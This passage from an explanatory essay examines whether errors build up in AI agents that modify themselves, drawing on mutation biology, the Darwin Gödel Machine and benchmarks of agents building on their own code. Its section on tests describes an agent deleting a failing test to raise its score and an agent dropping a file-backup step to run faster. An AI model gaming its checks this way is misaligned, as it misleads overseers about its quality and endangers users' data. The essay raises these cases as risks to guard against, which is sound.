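If harmful changes outnumber good ones by ten to one, a test without a margin is selective enough for changes of 5 points but not for changes of 2. Adding the margin makes it selective enough for both. For changes of 0.2 points, the test barely distinguishes gains from losses with or without the margin, and no practical margin would make it selective enough. The margin lets fewer small losses through, but it also rejects most small gains.

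Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the noise. If they get different results on only 20 of the 500, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, still more than four times the loss. Reducing the standard error of a single score to 0.1 points, half the loss, would take 250,000 tasks.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions adds another error. If 20 equally good versions take the 500-task test, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. A developer who compares later versions with that score may reject real improvements, as an elitist algorithm does when its parent has an inflated score.

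Developers can get past this barrier by keeping old versions, which living populations cannot do. A single loss of 0.2 points is too small to detect, but a developer who tests the hundredth version against the first will find a gap of 20 points, more than six times the standard error. Finding the cause is harder. If one change out of 100 had done all the damage, a programmer could identify it in about seven tests by repeatedly halving the range of changes that might contain it. When the damage is spread over 100 changes, no single change is responsible, and going back to the first version would also undo every improvement made since.

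### Harms that tests miss or reveal too late

A larger benchmark gives a more precise score, but only for what it measures. If no task involves dates in leap years, a change that breaks the handling of those dates passes as often as a harmless one. In the acceptance model, t and f are equal for such changes, so the test does not select against them.

Selection can even favour such a fault. Suppose an agent makes itself faster by removing the step that backs up a file before editing it. Every test runs on files that nobody needs afterwards, so the tests measure the gain in speed but not the loss of safety. Elitism then keeps the faster version because it has the best score so far.

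Ordinary use can reveal faults that the tests missed, but this takes time. Suppose a hidden fault has a 2 per cent chance of being found with each new version, and the developer stores the last 50 versions. The chance that nobody finds the fault before the last sound version is deleted is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. If the developer stores the last 200 versions, it falls to about 2 per cent. For program code, this much storage is cheap. A large model's weights need far more space, so a developer may have reason to delete old ones sooner.

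A stored version may also no longer work. If later versions have converted a company's records to a new format, the old program may not be able to read them. Restoring a program does not undo what its successor did. If the faster agent has already destroyed a file that had no backup, the old version cannot recover it.

The tests need the same protection as the old version. An agent that can edit its own test suite might delete a test that keeps failing, which would raise its score without making it better. If the developer keeps the original tests where the agent cannot change them, the next comparison will show the fault. Otherwise, a version could be recorded as the best only because its tests were weaker.

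## Designed changes compared with random ones

A system that proposes better changes can rely on less selective tests, so its prospects depend partly on how it produces those changes. Mutations are random, but an agent that edits its own code can read the code, study a failed task and choose a change for a reason. Changes chosen this way are not guaranteed to be better, and recent experiments have begun to measure how much the reasoning helps.

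### Blind and directed variation

A mutation is no more likely to happen because it would help the organism. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) explain in *Historical Highlight* that a mutation's effect on the organism has no direct influence on the chemistry that produces it. Some kinds of mutation are more common than others, as in *E. coli*, but not because the organism needs them.

Variation is directed if changes are more likely than random ones to solve the problem that prompted them. Suppose a programmer edits a program after reading a crash report. The edit is directed if it is more likely to stop that crash than an edit by someone who had not seen the report.

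The biologist Salvador Luria and the physicist Max Delbrück devised the classic test for blind mutation in 1943. When a virus attacks a culture of *E. coli*, a few cells usually survive, and their descendants are resistant too. Either contact with the virus makes some cells resistant, or a few cells had already mutated and the virus killed the rest. The survivors look the same in both cases, but the amount their number varies between cultures should differ.

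If contact with the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, so cultures of equal size should have similar numbers of survivors. If mutations instead happen while the culture is growing, the number of survivors depends heavily on when they occur. A mutant that appears with ten doublings left produces 1,024 resistant cells, while one that appears with two left produces four. Most cultures should then have few or no resistant cells, and an occasional "jackpot" culture should have hundreds.

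Luria and Delbrück found that a few bacterial cultures contained far more virus-resistant cells than the others. The variance in the number of resistant cells ranged from 40.8 to 3,498 between separately grown cultures, compared with 3.8 to 27 between samples from a single large culture. They concluded that the mutations had happened before the bacteria were exposed to the virus.

Luria and Delbrück tested only one strain and one virus, and some bacteria do acquire resistance in a directed way. About half of bacteria have a CRISPR system, which can store a piece of an invading virus's DNA in the cell's genome and use it to recognise the virus later. Their strain lacked a working one. The evidence is weaker for claims that stress causes the specific mutations that relieve it. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* re-examined one such claim,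 about bacteria that gain the ability to grow where their parents starve. A fluctuation test and two other methods indicated that the mutants had arisen before the starvation began.

### The value of direction

The geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed a geometric model that shows how much the direction of a change matters. The model represents an organism with n traits as a point in n-dimensional space. One point is the optimum, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it is beneficial if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

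Let z be the organism's distance from the optimum before the mutation, and let θ be the angle between the mutation's direction and the direction of the optimum. The squared distance afterwards is

z² + r² - 2rz × cos θ,

which is less than z² only if

cos θ > r/(2z).

A cosine of 1 means that the step points straight at the optimum, and a cosine of 0 means that it goes off at a right angle. In many dimensions, nearly all random directions are close to a right angle from any given direction. The cosine of a random direction is roughly normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the chance that a random step helps is about

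1 - Φ(r√n/2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

| Number of traits n | Step of 1% of the distance | Step of 10% | Step of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 44% | 21% |
| 100 | 48% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 6% | Almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 31% | 3 in 10 million | Almost 0 |

Very small random steps help almost half the time, but only slightly. Large ones almost never help in a complex organism. Biologists call the resulting slowdown in adaptation the cost of complexity. On average, a random step of any size does harm. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses a version of the model in which the average harm grows with the square of the step's size.

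A directed step avoids this penalty because the condition for it to help, cos θ > r/(2z), does not depend on n. A step of 10 per cent of the distance to the optimum helps whenever its cosine is above 0.05, so it can point up to 87 degrees away from the optimum. A designer whose steps have a cosine of 0.1, which is very poor aim, would halve the distance in about 140 steps of the best size, whatever the number of traits. With 10,000 traits, random steps of the best size would take about 34,000 trials to do the same, even if a perfect test rejected every harmful one.

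The fourth premise of the threshold argument is that larger systems have more places where harm can occur. In Fisher's model, this matters a great deal for random changes but not for directed ones, as long as the designer aims them equally well as the system grows. The designer's aim might get worse if an AI system becomes harder to understand as it grows.

The model also simplifies by assuming that there is one fixed optimum and that every trait matters equally. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* found that when the optimum keeps moving, more complex organisms adapt in larger steps, the reverse of the classical result. Real populations also don't reach the optimum. According to *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals*, they should settle at a distance from it where beneficial mutations offset the harmful ones that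 drift has fixed.

### Random edits to software

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) tested the common belief among programmers that almost any random change to code would break it. They used 22 programs, including the compression program bzip2 and the search tool grep. They deleted, copied or swapped randomly chosen pieces of code and ran each program's tests on the result. They changed only code that the tests used, since edits elsewhere would have passed automatically.

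On average, 36.8 per cent of the altered programs still passed every test. That is almost the same as the share of influenza mutations that had little or no effect, though this may be a coincidence.

Weak tests explain only part of this robustness. For four small sorting programs whose tests covered every line, 27 per cent of variants still passed. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 of the surviving variants of one sorting program by hand, and all still sorted correctly. Some did redundant work or printed different spacing.

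Improvements were much rarer. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 random variants of each that still passed the original tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the bug. A success rate as low as one in 5,000 could explain this, and the 5,000 don't include variants that failed the tests. A competent programmer who knew about the bug would probably need far fewer attempts.

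### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that rewrites itself might be expected to work more like that programmer. The best-known experiment is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only if it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

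The first agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two simple tools, one for running commands and the other for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picked a parent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. A second model, OpenAI's o1, usually read the record of a task that the parent had failed and proposed a general improvement. The parent then made this change to its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code, and the system tested it on 10 to 200 tasks.

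After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. These changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

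Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions of the system. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so improvements to later agents could not help with editing. The other had no archive and always modified its latest working agent. Both did worse than the full system, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that self-improvement and the archive were both essential.

### Twelve repairs in 145 edits

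The system's best score can rise even if its failures did not guide its edits, because it may have made changes of mixed quality and kept the lucky ones. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) investigated whether failures guided the edits, using the system's public logs and a test inspired by Luria and Delbrück's experiment.

The test relies on the system having picked one of the parent's failed tasks at random for each edit. Suppose a parent has failed 40 tasks and its offspring solves four of them. If the record of the chosen task had no influence on the edit, the chance that this task is among the four would be 10 per cent. Adding up these chances over all the edits gives the number of chosen tasks expected to be repaired if feedback made no difference.

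The logs contained 145 suitable edits. Of these, 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The shortfall could be due to chance, but the result gives no evidence that the edits did better than chance. The test had an 89 per cent chance of detecting an increase of 8 percentage points in the repair rate, so it would probably have detected a large advantage.

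The average edit also raised the SWE-bench score only slightly, by 1.1 percentage points in the full system and 0.1 in the version without an archive. A typical edit in the full system fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. Some of these differences were luck too, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The version without an archive accepted every working edit, whatever its score, and its best score in 80 rounds was 23.3 per cent.

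Selection can raise a system's score steeply even if the average edit has no effect. Rong He estimated that the true effects of edits in the full system had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. With that spread, the best of ten edits should add about 10 points even if the average effect is zero. Three rounds of choosing the best of ten would therefore raise a score from 20 to 50 per cent, if the tests identified the best edit perfectly. Rong He simulated the actual system, including its noisy tests, with edits whose average effect was exactly zero.

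| Version | Highest score observed | Simulated median | Simulated range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The simulation shows that selection among edits with no average benefit would have been enough. It does not prove that the real system worked this way, particularly since the simulation's settings came from the same runs.

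Even so, the edits were much better than random mutations. Among edits that left a working agent, fixes slightly outnumbered breakages, whereas in yeast, harmful substitutions outnumbered beneficial ones by 13 to 1. About half of all attempts on SWE-bench left no working agent, but even a crude check catches these failures. An editor like this therefore needs a far less selective test than random mutation does.

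There was also no evidence that better agents made better edits, although Zhang and colleagues had assumed they would. Agents that edited themselves produced working offspring more often, in 49 per cent of attempts compared with 33 per cent when the first agent did all the editing. This gives selection more candidates without making the average candidate better.

### When feedback does direct repair

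Rong He's test can miss useful edits. An edit that fixes a cause shared by all the failures repairs the chosen task no more often than the others, so the test does not count it as directed. The system also prompted o1 to propose general improvements, and the agent that carried them out was never given the failed task. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines. The logs also come from a single system with models that are now old.

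He therefore ran controlled experiments in which the editor was shown the failure. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions by following short written instructions. The model was then given one question it had got wrong, with the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. With 14 of the 27 rewritten versions, the model got that question right, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

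Feedback directed these repairs, yet the overall score fell by an average of 19 percentage points. The new instructions made 31 per cent of previously correct answers wrong. Most of these answers were too long or in the wrong format, often because the model had rewritten the line that controlled length and format.

Adding mistaken rules to the instructions, such as one to round every result to the nearest ten, changed the outcome because one bad rule caused many failures and removing it could fix them all. The revised versions repaired the chosen question 61 per cent of the time and other failures 24 per cent of the time, and the average score rose by 5.4 points.

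A second study protected the answer format from editing and tested the new instructions on questions not used in the revision. Qwen3-4B repaired a failure 20 percentage points more often when it saw that failure than when it saw a similar one. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points, which could be chance. The score still improved only when the instructions contained a planted mistake. With the original instructions, eight rounds of revision did not raise the score on average.

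Gains therefore seem to depend on finding a fault that causes many failures. Some newer systems look for such faults deliberately. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes one called Self-Harness, which groups recurring failures and proposes a small change for each group. It keeps only changes that pass regression tests, which check that old abilities still work. The Mendel Gödel Machine's comparisons between tasks serve a similar purpose.

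Improvement after feedback is weak evidence that the feedback mattered. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied methods that revise a model's instructions in response to criticism. The methods often worked, but not for the reason their inventors gave. According to He, they did about as well when the feedback was deliberately wrong.

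### Evidence from newer models

The strongest evidence that AI-designed changes can be good before any selection comes from ELITE, the system in Ren, Rong and colleagues' *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026). In each round, the agent reads its own code, lists seven weaknesses and tries to fix each one in a separate copy. It then combines the fixes that seem compatible into one new version. Automatic checks confirm that the program runs, but the agent gets no benchmark results, and nothing else measures whether it has become better at its tasks.

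With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE improved from 60 to 85.6 per cent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 per cent with the same model and starting agent, but needed 810 evaluations. ELITE's gains carried over better to SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 63.3 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 64 for the starting agent.

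Ren and colleagues later tested the seven copies from the first successful round of one run. Six scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent, and the seventh fell to 3.3 per cent. All seven together still averaged between 66 and 72 per cent, well above their parent's 60. By comparison, the average edit in the original Darwin Gödel Machine raised the score by about one point.

Some of the edits solved the problems they were meant to solve. In a later round, the agent's command tool did not report failed commands and timed out on very long output. One copy fixed the first fault and another fixed the second. A version with both fixes handled a test command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed.

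But the starting agent was very simple, so the first improvements may have been easy to find. The first accepted update raised the score to 81.7 per cent. The next four added only 5 points in total, and two of them lowered the score. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, the final score averaged 59.4 per cent, no better than at the start.

ELITE also improved a more capable agent, Claude Opus 5.5 with an established scaffold. Six accepted updates raised its score from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent, or from 43 tasks to 50. But this was a single run, and nobody has applied Rong He's test to ELITE. The results show that newer models can make edits with a high average benefit. For the threshold argument, that average matters more than whether each edit repairs one particular failure.

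Another measure is the share of proposed changes that survive testing. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) analysed public logs of AI agents improving machine-learning code. In the first two rounds, 70 per cent of changes helped, but from the sixth round on, only 43 per cent did. The average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6 to 0.3 per cent. Some of the late successes may have been luck, because the scores are noisy.

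Other projects report lower shares. In *TDAD* (2026), a Claude agent made 15 changes to a tool for programmers, and four passed. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent used by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments on the code for training a small language model and found 20 improvements. Together, these made a larger model train 11 per cent faster.

About 3 per cent of the agent's changes (20 out of 700) were improvements, the same as the estimated share of beneficial substitutions in yeast. This does not mean that the agent chose its changes at random. In Fisher's model, a change of a given size is less likely to help the closer the system is to its optimum, so any designer's success rate should fall as the easy improvements run out. A fair comparison would test designed and random changes on the same starting program.

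In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) come close to comparing designed changes with random ones. They gave six AI research systems up to 100 experiments each to make a small language model more efficient in nine different ways. A conventional search program, which adjusts a fixed list of settings and learns from earlier results, had the same limit. The conventional search reduced the model from 50.3 million parameters to 26.4 million without losing too much quality, while systems that used Claude Opus 5 reduced it to between 13.2 and 17.8 million.

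The conventional search came last overall. It learns from its results, so purely random changes to the same settings would probably have done worse. But the AI systems could also rewrite the program, so part of their lead came from being able to make more kinds of changes.

### Large changes and valleys

Freedom to rewrite the program matters because some improvements require several changes at once. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents saved parameters by reusing the same block of the model instead of storing many blocks. They then added a separate adjustment for each use, so that the block could have a different effect each time.

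Random changes seldom produce improvements that need several changes at once. Suppose an improvement needs three specific substitutions in an RNA sequence, and any one or two of them alone would be harmful. At an error rate of one in a hundred per letter, only about one copy in 27 million has all three. By contrast, a programmer renaming a function that is used in 40 places can change the definition and every use in one edit, even though making only some of those changes would almost always break the program.

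Biologists describe such cases as valleys in the fitness landscape. Moving from one peak to a higher one requires passing through versions that are worse than either. Strict elitism blocks this route unless one change crosses the whole valley. A designer with foresight can plan the whole change and test only the result.

The Darwin Gödel Machine crossed valleys differently. It kept lower-scoring agents in its archive and gave them some chance of becoming parents, which required no foresight. The lineage of its best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56.

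The value of an individual edit is still hard to predict. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* tried to do so before running each edit, using the edit's text and its parent's score. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, the predictor was a simple formula, and a language model that understands the code may do better.

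### Errors that author and reviewer share

Large changes can also do more damage if the reasoning behind them is wrong. In Rong He's first experiment, one planted rule required the model to write numbers as words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". The model reviewed 12 failures caused by this rule and attributed six of them to not following the rule closely enough. None of its 12 revisions solved the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

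A reviewer with the same misunderstanding would approve those revisions. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain an error and a reviewer misses a fifth of errors. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the author's, two faulty changes get through. If half the errors come from a misunderstanding that both share, the reviewer misses all five of those and one of the other five, so six get through.

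Using different authors does not fully solve this. Schulte and colleagues cite studies in which separate teams independently wrote versions of critical software, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs, but the failures were not independent. Language models may have more in common than human teams do, because many learn from similar data.

Language models also tend to repeat themselves. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models alter a small program in chains of 300 successive changes, with no goal and no selection. In 87 per cent of the chains, more than 93 per cent of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Conventional random mutation did not produce this repetition. A language model's changes can therefore be far from random without being directed at any problem, and a model that keeps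 returning to the same structures may never produce one that works.

A model that designs both a change and the test for it may not look hard enough for its own mistakes. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models revised their own instructions and wrote the questions for evaluating each revision. Claude ran 14 to 18 test conversations at each stage and often rejected its own proposals, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 ran fewer than three and usually accepted the change.

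Developers have reason to rely on such judgements because running every version through a benchmark is expensive. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), for example, uses a language model to rank proposed edits and so avoid much of the testing. To measure how reliable such rankings are, Ji and Ding asked three language models to compare pairs of proposed changes, usually one that had worked and one that had not. To rule out a preference for whichever came first, they asked about each pair in both orders and counted only consistent answers.

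At the start of a project, the models picked the better change 82.8 per cent of the time. After three or more successful changes, this fell to 56.9 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Yet the models made a consistent choice for more of the pairs, 85 per cent instead of 76. When Ji and Ding also showed them a few similar past changes and whether each had worked, their accuracy at this later stage rose to 83.5 per cent.

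## Whether errors build up in AI systems that change themselves

Most benchmarks start every task from sound code, so they measure how often a single change helps or harms, but not what happens when an agent has to build on its own mistakes. In 2026 several research groups tested this by carrying an agent's work forward from one task to the next. The agents edited ordinary software, while their own models and scaffolds stayed the same. The experiments can therefore show whether a flaw in one version harms the next, but they cannot test the feedback Orgel described, in which errors damage whatever makes the later changes.

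### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark built from the histories of 50 Python projects. It has 100 sequences of three tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, that the projects' developers completed. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from its own. The instructions and tests are the same both times, so any consistent difference in success comes from the code the agent started from.

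The study tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Over 1,996 pairs of runs, the share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when the agents started from their own code. All ten combinations of system and model did worse. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall loss. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

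The gap was even larger when the agents had to pass all earlier tests as well as solve the new task. They did both 33.6 per cent of the time when they started from the developers' code, and 19.6 per cent of the time when they started from their own.

### Failures that nobody repaired

Pan and colleagues looked for the cause of the loss by separating cases where the agent's own code had already failed an earlier test from cases where it had passed every earlier test.

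| Agent's own starting code | Pairs of runs | All tests pass at the end, from developers' code | All tests pass at the end, from own code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | 7.6 points worse |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | 1.4 points worse |

About two-thirds of the starting points already failed a test, and the agents almost never repaired the fault. The figure of 1.9 per cent partly follows from the definition, since one unrepaired failure rules out success. But these agents were also worse at the new task. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, there was no detectable penalty, as the difference of 1.4 points was within the margin of error. Pan and colleagues then removed the few tasks that earlier work had solved or that they could not check. On the rest, the agents ended with all tests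 passing slightly more often when they started from their own code than from the developers'.

In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a patch from a string of text. Its version split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so it failed the tests. The next task was to make a related part of the program accept strings too. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty method and failed again.

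Nearly all the measurable load therefore came from specific faults that a test could detect, and very little from a general decline of the code. That is encouraging for developers, who can run the old tests after every change. The researchers hid these tests from the agents and carried every change forward whether or not it passed. This makes SWE-Maintain similar to a mutation-accumulation experiment, where selection is deliberately weak. A developer who rejected failing versions would pass on far fewer faults.

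Many of the inherited failures were also features that had never worked, because the agents had not finished them. The agents solved only about 43 per cent of the first tasks, so most second tasks began with something missing. In 28 per cent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no usable change on the previous task. These unfinished features differ from most harmful mutations, which break something that worked.

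A change could pass its tests and still cause failures later. One agent had to adapt a scheduling library to a newer version of Python. The developers had applied their fix to the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. New code from the project's history then relied on the broader fix, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version on a task unrelated to the original change. Yampolskiy worried about bugs of this kind, which do no harm until something else changes. Few of them have time to appear in a sequence of three tasks.

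### Longer chains

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used longer chains and larger tasks. They reconstructed 98 milestones from the histories of seven open-source projects, in chains of 9 to 23. They tested 12 models: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. Leading models scored more than 80 per cent on separate milestones that started from sound code. When each milestone built on the agent's own earlier work, the best score was 38 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6.

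These figures combine how many of the required new tests pass with how many old tests the agent breaks for each new one it passes. They are not pass rates, though other researchers have cited them as such. An average milestone has 17 new tests and about 6,200 old ones. An agent that passed all 17 but broke 100 old ones, fewer than 2 per cent, would score only about 26 per cent. No model passed every test in more than about 13 per cent of the milestones in a chain.

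The agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but damage to old ones accumulated. Deng and colleagues tracked each newly failing test until the agent fixed it or the chain ended. With Claude Opus 4.6, failures inherited from earlier milestones became increasingly common towards the end of the chain, because new errors appeared faster than the agent fixed them.

Agents that read more of the existing code tended to do better, and those that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests did worst. Newer models also did better. In Claude Code, the score rose from 15 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 to 30 per cent with Sonnet 4.6, and from 26 per cent with Opus 4.5 to 36 per cent with Opus 4.6.

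### Code that becomes harder to change

A program can pass its tests and still become harder to work on. The computer scientist Meir Lehman argued decades ago that software in use has to keep changing, and that change makes it more complex unless someone works to simplify it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this happens to code written by agents. It has 36 problems, with 196 stages in total. In each problem, an agent writes a program and then extends it several times as the requirements grow. For example, a tool that searches Python files must later handle JavaScript and C++, and then Go, Rust and Java.

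The researchers used two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. As the work went on, erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options.

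The 15 models were Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, six GPT models from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, Composer 2, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and MiniMax M2.7. None solved any problem from start to finish. At 14.8 per cent of the stages, the best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test.

Orlanski and colleagues also examined 473 Python projects, most of them written mainly by people. Erosion rose in 53 per cent of these, and much more slowly than in the agents' code. The speeds are only roughly comparable, because each stage of the benchmark adds a whole feature, while an update to a real project may change only a few lines. Telling the agents to avoid common bad habits made their initial code better, but in most cases it still deteriorated about as fast as it did without that instruction.

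Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* has results for newer models. The table gives each model's highest-ranked run, with the average for the 473 projects for comparison.

| Model | Stages with every test passed | Stages with core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 76% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 49% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 70.9% | 66% | 38% |
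| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 72.4% | 47% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 74.0% | 70% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 69.4% | 56% | 16% |
| Average of 473 projects | | | 34% | 19% |

The newer models were better at meeting the core requirements but hardly better at keeping every test passing. GPT-6 Astra's code was less verbose than the average project, but its complexity was still concentrated in a few large functions. These averages do not show whether the code still gets worse from one stage to the next.

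It is also unclear how much erosion matters to an agent. In cases where the inherited code passed all earlier tests, Pan and colleagues found no link between failure on the next task and any of six properties of the earlier change, including its size and complexity. But that analysis included only 36 failures, in sequences too short for much erosion to build up.

Agent scaffolds are software too, and developers revise them constantly. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) studied successive versions of such scaffolds and found that rapid change did not consistently improve the agents.

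### Models that learn from their own output

An AI lineage can also pass on errors through training data, if one model writes the text the next one learns from. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained this way get worse with each generation, an effect known as model collapse. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) describes how such models lose the diversity of the original data, beginning with its rarest parts.

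The cause is sampling. Suppose that a phrase appears in one text out of 1,000, and that the next model learns from 1,000 texts written by the current one. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the phrase. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would then never write it again, and nor would its successors. This is genetic drift, with texts in place of organisms, and as with Muller's ratchet the loss is permanent. (Real language models generalise, so they might still produce the phrase.)

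Sampling also adds a small random error to each model's estimate of how common the remaining things are. The next model inherits that error and adds its own. If the added errors are independent, the typical total error after 100 generations is ten times that of the first model.

Outside data prevents errors from building up without limit in this way. If a tenth of every training set is real text, each generation removes about a tenth of the error it inherits. Orgel's formula then applies with b = 0.9, and if every generation adds the same amount of new error, the total levels off at ten times that amount. With 1 per cent real text, it levels off at 100 times that amount, and with none it keeps growing. Lost phrases can also return, because the real text still contains them.

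A developer can also keep all the earlier data and add each model's output to it. Each new batch then changes the total less than the one before, and the hundredth makes up only a hundredth of it, so its errors have little influence. Under the same assumptions as before, the typical error after 100 generations is less than 1.3 times that of the first model. By then the original data is only 1 per cent of the total, but none of the models that wrote the rest had drifted far.

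These methods preserve what the first model learned, but filtering a model's output with an outside check can produce a better one. If a model writes programs and only those that pass a sound set of tests go into the next training set, correct programs become more common, as in the experiment by Rad and colleagues. The filter cannot bring back a kind of program that the model no longer writes, so it works best alongside the original data.

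### What counts as closed

Zenil argues that a lineage trained on its own output must degenerate if the share of outside information falls towards zero. He says predictions of runaway self-improvement assume this condition, because they describe systems that need less and less input from people or their surroundings. As a solution, he proposes combining neural networks with methods that search for the rules that produced the data.

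But a system can get outside information without people. An AI that runs programs, carries out experiments or has a proof checker examine its mathematics gets results it does not determine itself. Zenil's own definition of outside information includes feedback from the environment, simulation results and outputs that an external checker has approved, so an autonomous laboratory would not be closed in this sense.

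His proofs also cover only models that learn to imitate a body of data, so they don't cover an agent that edits its scaffold and keeps the version with the best test results. The argument applies most directly to a model that writes its successor's training data and is the only judge of it.

### The pace of AI-assisted research

Progress at Anthropic seems to be speeding up, whereas it should be slowing if errors were already building up in the systems that produce new models. After examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees, METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes this figure as uncertain, since estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies'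 models.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

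According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A growing burden of errors would eventually show up as such a bottleneck, because repairs would take up more and more of each generation's work. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this assumes that no such burden appears.

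Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

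The two statements can both be true. The article uses the term broadly, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could account for much of a laboratory's progress without making that progress faster than before, if the remaining problems are also getting harder.

### Progress with the checks in place

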